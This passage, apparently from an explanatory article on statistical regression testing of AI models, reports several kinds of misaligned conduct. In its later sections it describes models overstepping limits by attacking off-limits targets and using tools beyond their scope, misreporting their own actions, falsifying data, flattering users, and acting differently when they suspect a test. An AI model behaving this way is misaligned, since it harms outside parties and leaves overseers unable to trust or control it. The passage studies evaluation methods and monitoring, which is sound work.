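Pooling six benchmarks can also hide a loss on one of them. With another 8-bit version of the small Llama model, the pooled test showed no significant change (*p* = 0.21), although the model had lost 17 tasks and gained only 4 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the most lopsided benchmark, using simulations of how lopsided the worst of six would be by chance. For this model, that test gave *p* = 0.014. They flag a model if any of three such tests is significant. This catches more real losses but could in principle raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, though it stayed below that in their simulations.

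### Should an evaluator count flips or accuracy?

McNemar's test can't detect changes that cancel out. If an update fixes 100 tasks and breaks 100 others, the statistic is zero, just as it would be if almost nothing had changed. Kübler and colleagues report that switching Llama 3.1 8B to 8-bit weights broke 1,095 tasks and fixed 1,106, so the mean moved by only 0.04 points even though 8.7% of the results changed.

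Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so evaluators should measure how differently it behaves as well as how many tasks it solves. They tested six kinds of quantization on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

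The many changes nearly cancel out, although one might expect random disturbances to do more harm than good, since most answers are right to begin with and each multiple-choice question has only one right answer. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the margin between a model's top two answers, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer also has about a one in three chance of becoming right, or somewhat better because the options aren't equally likely.

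Kübler and colleagues dispute the claim that differences of up to 2 points are negligible, since their test found strong evidence of a loss at 0.79 points. They also object that flips happen without any change to the model. When they repeated the original Llama test with the same command, 331 results (1.3%) changed. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero, but small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can still change the answers.

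Their best evidence comes from two 8-bit versions of the small Llama model. One had a flip rate of 8.7% and no measurable loss of accuracy, while the other had a flip rate of 9.0% and a clear loss. A rule that rejected every model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both.

This is a good argument against using flips to decide whether a model is worse, but it doesn't show that flips are harmless. The quantized model's flip rate of 8.7% is more than six times the rate in the identical rerun, so the model does behave differently, and a customer whose software depends on particular answers may notice. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips did worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4. But some of those models may have been a point or two less accurate, which would be enough to explain their worse conversations.

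An evaluator can report both the change in score and the number of flips. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) does this for quantized models by splitting flips into gains and losses, then calculating the change in score from the number of flips and the share that are gains. In the invented comparison, 62.5% of the 160 flips are gains, so the change is again 160 × (2 × 0.625 − 1) / 1,000, or 4.0 points. That figure may be enough for a customer who only wants a more capable model, but the number of flips is more useful to one who wants results on individual tasks to stay the same.

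### Flips without any change in the model

A significant gain in the mean doesn't show which individual flips are real. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on any one run. Two runs of that model give a pass then a failure with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and a failure then a pass with the same probability, so the chance of a flip is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a task the model always solves or always fails, 18% if *p* is 0.9 and 50% if *p* is 0.5.

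If an evaluator ran the same model twice on 100 tasks with *p* = 0.5, about 25 tasks would appear fixed and about 25 would appear to regress, all by chance. If the invented comparison contained 100 such tasks, chance would account for about 50 of its 160 flips, leaving about 75 real fixes and 35 real regressions. The mean would still rise by about 4.0 points, because the false fixes and false regressions cancel out on average.

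Luck can also hide a real regression. Suppose the pass rate on a task falls from 90% to 60%. With one run per model, the old model passes and the new one fails only 36% of the time. In 58% of cases, both models get the same result, and in the remaining 6%, the new model appears to have fixed a failure.

### Why rerunning only the failures is misleading

To save money, a developer may run the new model only on tasks that the old one failed. Some tasks will then look fixed even if the new model is no better. If each model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the old model fails about 50 of them on a given run, and the new model solves about 25 of those. The developer counts these as fixes and sees no regressions, because the new model never ran on the tasks that the old one happened to pass.

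This is an example of regression to the mean, which is unrelated to regressions in software. Results picked for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time, and results picked for being unusually good tend to be worse, because the original results were partly due to luck.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measures the role of chance in results from SkillsBench, which compares AI agents with and without an added "skill". An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The analysis covers 1,202 comparisons with at least two runs on each side. It holds back one run from each side and uses the others to pick the comparisons in which the skill seemed to do harm. In those comparisons, the average loss was 56.2 points on the runs used for picking but only 9.9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8) on the runs held back. Some of the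 harm was therefore real, but most of the apparent loss was due to chance.

A developer can control for chance by running the old model again on the tasks it failed. In the invented comparison, the new model solves 100 of the 244 tasks that the old one failed. If the old model solved 25 of those 244 on a second try, the evidence would support a gain of about 75 tasks, not 100. Neither run would reveal regressions, which the developer can find only by running the new model on tasks the old one passed.

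### Repeated runs

To tell whether results on a task differ between two models, an evaluator has to run both models on it several times and compare their pass rates. Fisher's exact test is a common method when there are few runs. It calculates how often randomly dividing the task's passes and failures between the two models would give a split at least as uneven as the real one.

The table shows what this test can detect when the old model passes every run. The last column gives the highest pass rate the new model could have for the fall to be significant at the 5% level.

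| Runs per model | Old model's pass rate | Highest new pass rate that is a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | none |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 50 | 100% | 88% |

With three runs per model, the difference on a task isn't significant even if one model passes every run and the other fails every run, because chance would produce a split like that, in either direction, 10% of the time. With ten runs per model, a task that was always solved has to drop to being solved half the time for the change to be significant.

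### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient scores lower on a depression questionnaire after therapy. The patient may have improved, or may just have filled in the form differently that day. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed dividing the change in a patient's score by the typical error in such changes. If the result, called the Reliable Change Index, is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the change is larger than measurement error would usually produce.

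Cacioli applied this index in his comparison of Llama and Qwen versions, with a benchmark question in place of the patient and ten runs in place of the questionnaire. The calculation has three steps:

- error of one model's pass rates = *SD* × √(1 − *r*)
- error of a change = √(old error² + new error²)
- index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / error of a change

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the pass rates across all questions, and *r* is their reliability, the share of this variation that isn't due to chance. Cacioli estimated *r* by splitting the ten runs at random into two halves of five 1,000 times and checking how closely their pass rates agreed. For the four models, *r* was between 0.966 and 0.996.

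By this measure, 21% of the questions changed reliably between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions. Improvements and regressions were almost equally common. For Llama, 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% regressed, while for Qwen, 15.3% improved and 12.7% regressed. Most of the other questions could hardly have changed, because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. Cacioli excluded these questions, which made up 52% of all 2,000 for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Of the remaining Qwen questions, 86% changed reliably.

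However, the index probably counts some luck as change. It uses the same error for every question, and that error is small because so many questions have a pass rate of 0% or 100%. For both pairs of models, a change of two passes in ten is enough to count as reliable. But if a question has a 50% pass rate with both versions, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single error is a simplification. He reports that even more changes counted as reliable when he used separate errors for easy and hard questions, but this doesn't remove the problem for questions of middling difficulty.

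The largest changes are much less likely to be due to chance. Half of the 560 reliable changes between the Qwen versions were at least 90 points, such as a drop from ten passes in ten to one. If a question's true pass rate stayed at 50%, chance would produce a change that large in about one of every 25,000 comparisons. So about 14% of the benchmark almost certainly went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, or the reverse. For Llama, the median reliable change was 50 points.

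Cacioli lists other limits. He tested only two updates, both of small models, on one benchmark and at one temperature, and he ran compressed versions of all the models.

### Testing hundreds of tasks at once

A sound statistical test can still produce false alarms when an evaluator applies it to many tasks. At the 5% level, 1,000 unchanged tasks could yield up to 50 apparently significant changes. Xu and Wu ran three OpenAI models 50 times on each of 900 tasks. To limit false alarms, they controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flagged tasks.

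Their method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

1. Calculate a *p*-value for each task with Fisher's exact test.
2. Rank the tasks from the smallest *p*-value to the largest.
3. Compare each *p*-value with 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, the limit is 0.01% for the first, 0.02% for the second and 0.5% for the fiftieth.
4. Find the last task in the ranking that is below its limit, and flag it and every task above it.

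Xu and Wu then applied their 20-point minimum, since a change can be real but too small to matter.

With this procedure, five runs per model are often too few to identify single regressions. The smallest possible *p*-value is then 0.8%, which occurs when one model passes all five runs and the other passes none. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 159 tasks had reversed this completely. With ten runs per model, it would flag even a single complete reversal.

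### What a permutation test can check

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the real one, using shuffled data instead of a theoretical distribution. The evaluator randomly reassigns the labels "old" and "new" many times, repeats the whole analysis after each shuffle and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. The labels can be shuffled in two ways, which test different hypotheses.

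For each task, Xu and Wu pooled the results of the old model's 50 runs with those of the new model's 50, split them again at random and repeated their full procedure. In 1,000 such shuffles, the share of tasks flagged as reliably changed was 0.0% at the 95th percentile in all nine comparisons. This is strong evidence that the changes aren't all noise. It doesn't prove that all 457 reliable changes are real, because the Benjamini–Hochberg limits become looser when many tasks have changed. At a 5% false discovery rate, up to about 23 of the 457 could still be due to chance, though the 20-point minimum probably removes some of those.

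The other way is to keep all the runs on a task together and swap the two models' results for the whole task. To test the difference in mean score after repeated runs, Kübler and colleagues average each model's runs on each task, swap the models' averages at random on each task, and check how often the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. They average the runs first because counting them as separate tasks would exaggerate the evidence. If an evaluator ran the invented comparison five times and got identical results, treating them as 5,000 tasks would raise McNemar's statistic from 10 to 50 without adding any information.

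Swapping whole tasks works for testing the change in the mean, but it can't show how many tasks changed by chance, because a task that went from ten passes to none becomes one that went from none to ten, which is still a large change. Cacioli seems to have shuffled in this way. His limits for chance, 229 regressions for Llama and 299 for Qwen, are almost exactly what one would get if a coin toss decided the direction of each changed question (426 for Llama and 560 for Qwen).

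This also makes the conflict in his Llama counts more important. The counts in his check add up to 591 changed questions, not 426. His claim that the Llama changes exceed chance holds only if these larger counts are compared with a limit that seems to come from the smaller total. The large changes in pass rates are better evidence that many questions did change.

### What one run per task misses

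Both studies also checked how many of these changes an evaluator would have found with a single run. Cacioli compared his results for Llama with one run per question at temperature zero. The single run missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. It also showed changes on 329 questions, 83 (25%) of which had not changed reliably.

The second figure is 25% of the flips, although the paper's summary and Xu and Wu describe it as 25% of unchanged questions. Only about 5% of the 1,572 questions without a reliable change flipped in the single run. The ten runs used a temperature of 0.7, and the difference from the single run's temperature may also explain some of the disagreement.

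Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 runs at random for each model and task. Over their nine comparisons, this gave 2,700 pairs of results:

| Result with 50 runs per model | Looked fixed in one run | Looked regressed in one run | Looked unchanged in one run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 120 | 8 | 127 | 255 |
| Reliably regressed | 10 | 87 | 105 | 202 |
| Practically the same | 25 | 26 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
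| Too uncertain to classify | 66 | 54 | 255 | 375 |
| Total | 221 | 175 | 2,304 | 2,700 |

In the single runs, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions looked like regressions. Another 105 looked unchanged and 10 looked like fixes. The single runs showed 175 apparent regressions in total, not far from the true number, but only half of those were among the 202. A developer who investigated all 175 would spend much of the time on tasks with no reliable loss and would miss most of the real regressions.

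### Agents vary even more

An agent takes many steps on each task, and a small early difference can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

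Mean scores varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and scaffold. DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with nothing changed. Even with the temperature set to zero, Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with one scaffold. If a developer reports a gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each agent, the two agents may be equally good.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, or pieces of words. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

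Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than the mean does. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with the scaffold used in its training. Given five attempts, the agent would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on 37.4% of tasks. The mean can look steady despite this variation. In an older test reported in *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of tasks in each of six runs, but 32.7% of tasks at least once.

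Scores can vary between runs even when tasks give partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in real business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

### How many runs are worth paying for?

For comparing mean scores, adding tasks is better than repeating runs if new tasks are available. Wang divides the variance of a gain into data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's random answers. With *K* runs on each of *N* tasks, the variance of the gain is (data noise + prediction noise / *K*) / *N*. Repeating runs reduces only the contribution of prediction noise, while adding tasks reduces both, so for a fixed total number of runs, the variance is lowest with one run per task.

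Usually, though, the number of tasks is fixed, and repeated runs can then help a lot. Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming tasks, two typical models must differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable with one run each. Averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of the full benchmark each agent needs. They assumed typical variation between runs, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain:

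| Real gain in mean score | Full runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

These numbers measure only the chance variation between runs. Wang describes two models that each give the same answers every time and solve 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions. Repeating the test would give the same gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Thirty-six runs of SWE-bench Verified can show that one agent is better at those 500 tasks, but they may not show that it is better at fixing software in general.

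The number of tasks needed is also hard to predict. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examines how much of a benchmark an evaluator needs to decide between two agents. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, more than a quarter of the comparisons remained undecided even with 95% of the tasks.

One run per task may be enough if the results hardly vary, but an evaluator can't know this without repeating some runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs always agreed, one run per task would give the same score at a fifth of the cost. The paper proposes spending part of the budget on repeats and using them to estimate the uncertainty in the rest.

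To reduce the number of runs, Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found that 5,604 never flipped. The remaining questions included 89% of the flips caused by one kind of quantization and 86% of those caused by another. Dropping tasks this way is reasonable for small changes to the same model but risky for a new model. The dropped tasks include those the old model always solves, and a customer would probably be most upset if the new model failed one of these.

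An evaluator can find out which tasks have changed by running each task once and then repeating only the flips. In the invented comparison, ten more runs of both models on the 160 flips would take 3,200 runs, against 20,000 for all 1,000 tasks. The evaluator should leave the first run out of the new pass rates, because it was used to choose which tasks to repeat. Repeating the flips would remove most of the false ones but would not find regressions that the first run missed. To estimate how many such regressions there are, the evaluator could run both models ten more times on a random 100 of the 696 tasks that both solved, which would take another 2,000 runs.

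## How can a higher average go with more severe failures?

A mean score gives every task the same weight, whether a failure would waste a minute of the user's time or wipe a company's records. A new model can therefore improve on many low-stakes tasks, get worse on a few dangerous ones and still have a higher mean.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 tasks in the invented comparison are high-severity, meaning a failure in real use would do serious harm. The other 960 are routine.

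| Invented comparison | Old model solves | New model solves | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 routine tasks | 720 (75.0%) | 768 (80.0%) | 240 | 192 |
| 40 high-severity tasks | 36 (90.0%) | 28 (70.0%) | 4 | 12 |
| All 1,000 tasks | 756 (75.6%) | 796 (79.6%) | 244 | 204 |

The mean rises by 4.0 points while severe failures triple from 4 to 12. To see why, write the mean as a sum over slices, which are subsets of the tasks. Each slice's score counts in proportion to its share of the tasks:

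- old mean = 0.96 × 75.0% + 0.04 × 90.0% = 75.6%
- new mean = 0.96 × 80.0% + 0.04 × 70.0% = 79.6%
- change = 0.96 × 5.0 − 0.04 × 20.0 = 4.8 − 0.8 = 4.0 points

The severe tasks make up only 4% of the benchmark, so a 20-point drop on them lowers the mean by 0.8 points. A one-point gain on the routine tasks offsets a 24-point drop on the severe ones. Even if the new model failed all 40 severe tasks, its mean would be 76.8%, still above the old model's.

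These weights depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers included, and a customer's work may have a different mix. If severe tasks made up 30% of a customer's work, the old model would solve 79.5% of it and the new one 77.0%. At 20%, the two models would solve equal shares. Reweighting accounts for how often severe tasks come up, but it still counts a severe failure as no worse than a routine one.

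### Hidden stratification

This concern became prominent in medical imaging. In 2020, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described "hidden stratification", in which a good average hides poor results on an important but unlabelled subgroup.

One of their examples was software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured how often it ranked an image with a collapsed lung above one without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. The software seems to have learned to recognize the treatment as well as the disease. It did worse on the untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

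Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied single models, but the same thing could happen when a model is updated. A retrained version that relied even more on chest drains could score higher on average while missing more untreated patients. An evaluator would notice this only if someone had recorded which patients had drains.

### How much can 40 tasks show?

Of the 40 severe tasks in the invented comparison, the new model fails 9 that the old model passed and passes 1 that the old model failed. If regressions and fixes were equally likely, the chance of nine or more regressions in ten changes would be 11 in 1,024 (one-sided exact McNemar's test, *p* = 0.011). The gain over all 1,000 tasks was also significant, so the evaluator has good evidence that the new model is better on average but worse on severe tasks.

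The *p*-value is valid only if the evaluator chose the severe tasks before seeing the results. Someone who searched 20 unrelated groups of tasks for a bad result could find one this lopsided by chance up to about a fifth of the time.

With so few tasks, it is much harder to show that a model is safe. Suppose the new model had solved all 40. If its true failure rate on such tasks is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)⁴⁰. That chance is still 5% when *q* is 7.2%, so a model that fails about one severe task in 14 could pass the whole slice. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* tasks without a failure.

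| Severe tasks, all solved | Failure rate the result can't rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit also applies only to tasks like the ones tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate with that prompt is below about 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation. Apollo also warned that the low rates it measured were weak evidence about the model's behaviour, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

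### "No significant drop" and non-inferiority

OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of harmful requests that combine text and images, but worse on hate. The company says "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". A drop can be large and still not be statistically significant, and this is more likely when fewer prompts are tested.

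Medical researchers use a stricter method to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment is about as good as the existing one. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss that large. A model's developer can do the same, and then has to show that any loss is small rather than merely fail to find one.

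Suppose the invented new model had done better on the severe tasks, with only three regressions and one fix. It would solve 34 of 40, against 36 for the old model. The one-sided *p*-value would be 0.31, so a developer could truthfully report no significant drop. But the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 5, so the model would fail a test that required ruling out a loss of more than 2 points.

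A large test can show that a loss is statistically significant even when it is small enough to accept. The 0.79-point loss that Kübler and colleagues found in a compressed Llama model was highly significant, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the model would pass if the margin allowed a loss of up to 2 points. Their disagreement with Dutta and colleagues over whether such losses are negligible is therefore partly about what margin to use.

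A non-inferiority test needs many tasks and can miss losses that build up over several updates. If the two models are equally good and 10% of severe tasks change result between them, the evaluator needs about 2,000 severe tasks to give the new model an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. Few benchmarks have that many. If the developer compares each update only with the version before it, five updates that each lose 1.9 points could all pass. Comparing every release with the same older model would prevent this.

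### GPT-4o and the tests that users liked

A failure that no task tests for does not lower the average. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

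The results before launch had looked good. OpenAI tested the model on its usual maths, coding, chat and personality sets, then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

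OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. An A/B test is a like-for-like comparison in that both versions serve ordinary users at the same time. However, this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's A/B tests judge models partly by the same ratings. The new version was therefore likely to get good ratings whether or not its answers were better. A larger test might not have helped, because users may well give a thumbs-up to a model that has just praised their bad idea.

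OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", but Astra is also more capable. In the hacking tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 100% of the vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, compared with 85% for Sol.

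OpenAI's broadest evidence on alignment comes from 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Sol and Astra continued the same conversations from the same point, and an automated monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol received 73 flags at this level and Astra 34. If each flag was on a separate task, the *p*-value for this difference is about 0.0002. Neither model reached level 4, and Astra was flagged at levels 1 and 2 on 13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for Sol. Astra did worse in a few ways, such as searching more often for credentials like passwords and access keys.

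This comparison is close to like for like. Its main weakness is that a language model simulated the tools, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a much rarer situation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). It gave models hard cybersecurity challenges in 100 simulated scenarios, with five runs each, and checked whether they would attack an outside software project that nobody had asked them to touch. The instructions named the permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated all the responses,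 so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

AISI's comparison is less clean than OpenAI's, for several reasons:

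- Astra may have suspected that the targets weren't real. Souly and colleagues think this could have driven some of the attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning.
- Some runs ended while the model was still trying to complete an early step. A more capable model gets further before its turns run out, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's skill and not a greater tendency to attack.
- Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol never asked. A human operator who answered no might have stopped some of Astra's attacks.
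- GPT-5.5 ran on only some of the scenarios, so its zero is weaker evidence.

The choice of scenarios has a limited effect on the main result. For some follow-up tests, AISI used the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials, but those ten account for only 50 of the roughly 500 runs in the main result. Even if Astra had attacked in all 50, its rate in the other 90 scenarios would be about 21%.

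The rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. In an earlier AISI test, which OpenAI describes in the system card, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI has since made its simulation more realistic, which may explain some of the increase. In the ten worst scenarios, adding one line that said anything not listed was out of scope reduced the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

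Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look better than it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up on an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In one experiment, they recorded no attacks by Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, and they suggest this may be partly because the model suspected it was in an alignment test. They left Astra out of that experiment because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

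They also found that questioning a model isn't a good substitute for watching it work. Six of the seven models tested frequently went ahead with attacks that, when asked directly, the models said would harm real people. A benchmark made up only of questions about right and wrong would have given those models credit for their answers.

OpenAI ran a test much like AISI's, but the two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking problems and left a second, forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. With safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both tests measure whether a model that is stuck will attack something off limits, but the off-limits target is part of the test setup in OpenAI's and belongs to an outsider in AISI's. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match its test, although its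 training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in general. It also warns that the zero rate doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary.

The slice formula gives a rough idea of how the companies' and governments' results could both be right. On ordinary coding tasks, Astra's rate of serious flags is about 0.07 points lower than Sol's, but in AISI's scenarios its attack rate is 22.9 points higher. If more than about three tasks in 1,000 were like AISI's, Astra would have more severe failures than Sol in total. This is only an illustration, because the two tests count different things and customers use Astra with its safeguards on. But it shows that a very small share of unusual tasks could outweigh a large improvement on everyday tasks.

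### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its Astra findings, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. However, it was worse at staying within its instructions and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately report what it had done, as Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

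These two changes may be related. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also bypass obstacles that were put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Neither report includes test figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement or the regression was, or whether the two models were given the same tests.

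A more capable model's failures may also do more harm. AISI later tested another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on breaking into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it succeeded in every completed run, as GPT-6 Astra did, while Sol failed every time. The test measured skill with safeguards off, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its instructions. But if two models ignored their instructions equally often, the one that could break into such a network would be more dangerous.

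### Separate rates for each level

An evaluator who knows how severe each failure is must still decide how to count the failures. The simplest way is to report a separate rate for each level or kind of harm. OpenAI does this in a test of office and browser work. The overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra under the default settings. The rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 7.4% to 4.3%, and the rate of data leaks fell from 8.8% to 4.5%.

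Separate rates let readers judge which harms matter. A bank might care most about the transactions and a hospital about the leaks. But each rate rests on fewer failures, and the rates can move in opposite directions. When OpenAI gave Astra a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. Differences that small are probably due to chance, and a table with enough rows will nearly always contain a rate that got worse.

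### Weighted sums

A weighted sum avoids this by giving each failure penalty points according to its severity. Researchers in machine translation have done this for years. In a scheme that Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used in 2021, a small punctuation error gets 0.1 points, other minor errors get 1, a major error gets 5, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation gets 25. Similarly, in medicine, doctors graded possible recommendations for NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark based on real requests for specialist advice, by how much harm they could do, including the harm of omitting one the patient needed.

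A weighted sum gives a single ranking and forces the evaluator to state how many routine failures are as bad as one severe failure. But the ranking can depend entirely on that number. In the invented comparison, let a routine failure cost 1 point:

| Points per severe failure | Old model's penalty | New model's penalty | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 204 | New |
| 5 | 260 | 252 | New |
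| 6 | 264 | 264 | Tie |
| 10 | 280 | 312 | Old |
| 25 | 340 | 492 | Old |

The new model scores higher than the old one if the penalty for a severe failure is less than 6 points, and lower if it is more. Penalties of 5 and 10 are both reasonable. Freitag and colleagues settled on 5 points for a major error, while an earlier version of the framework they adapted recommended 10.

Heavy weights also make the result less certain, because it then depends mostly on a few severe tasks. At a weight of 10 points, the old model leads by 32, with a standard error of about 34. At 5 points, the new model leads by 8, with a standard error of 20. Neither lead is significant, although the gain on routine tasks and the loss on severe ones are each significant when tested separately.

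Some people would also object to letting routine fixes offset severe failures at all. Even if each severe failure counts for 25 points, fixing 200 routine failures offsets 8 new severe ones. That may be acceptable if a severe failure means a lost afternoon of work, but not if it means a patient's death.

### A veto

A veto rules out such trades by rejecting the new model if it fails any severe task that the old one solved, however much it improves elsewhere. It needs no weights. OpenAI uses a similar rule within single tasks when it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. In its multi-turn test, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This makes sense when an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

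Across a whole slice, though, a strict veto is very sensitive to chance. If the new model is identical to the old one and both solve each of the 40 severe tasks 95% of the time, each task has a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 0.05) of appearing to regress. The chance of at least one apparent regression in 40 tasks is then 86%, so the veto would usually reject a model that hadn't changed. It would also become harder to pass as the developer added severe tasks, which discourages thorough testing. Running each severe task many times and counting only confirmed regressions would remove most of these false alarms.

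The other objection is that a veto can keep a worse model in use, and repeated runs don't solve this. If the old model failed 12 severe tasks and the new one fixed 11 of them but failed one that the old model had passed, severe failures would fall from 12 to 2. A strict veto would still reject the new model because of that one new failure.

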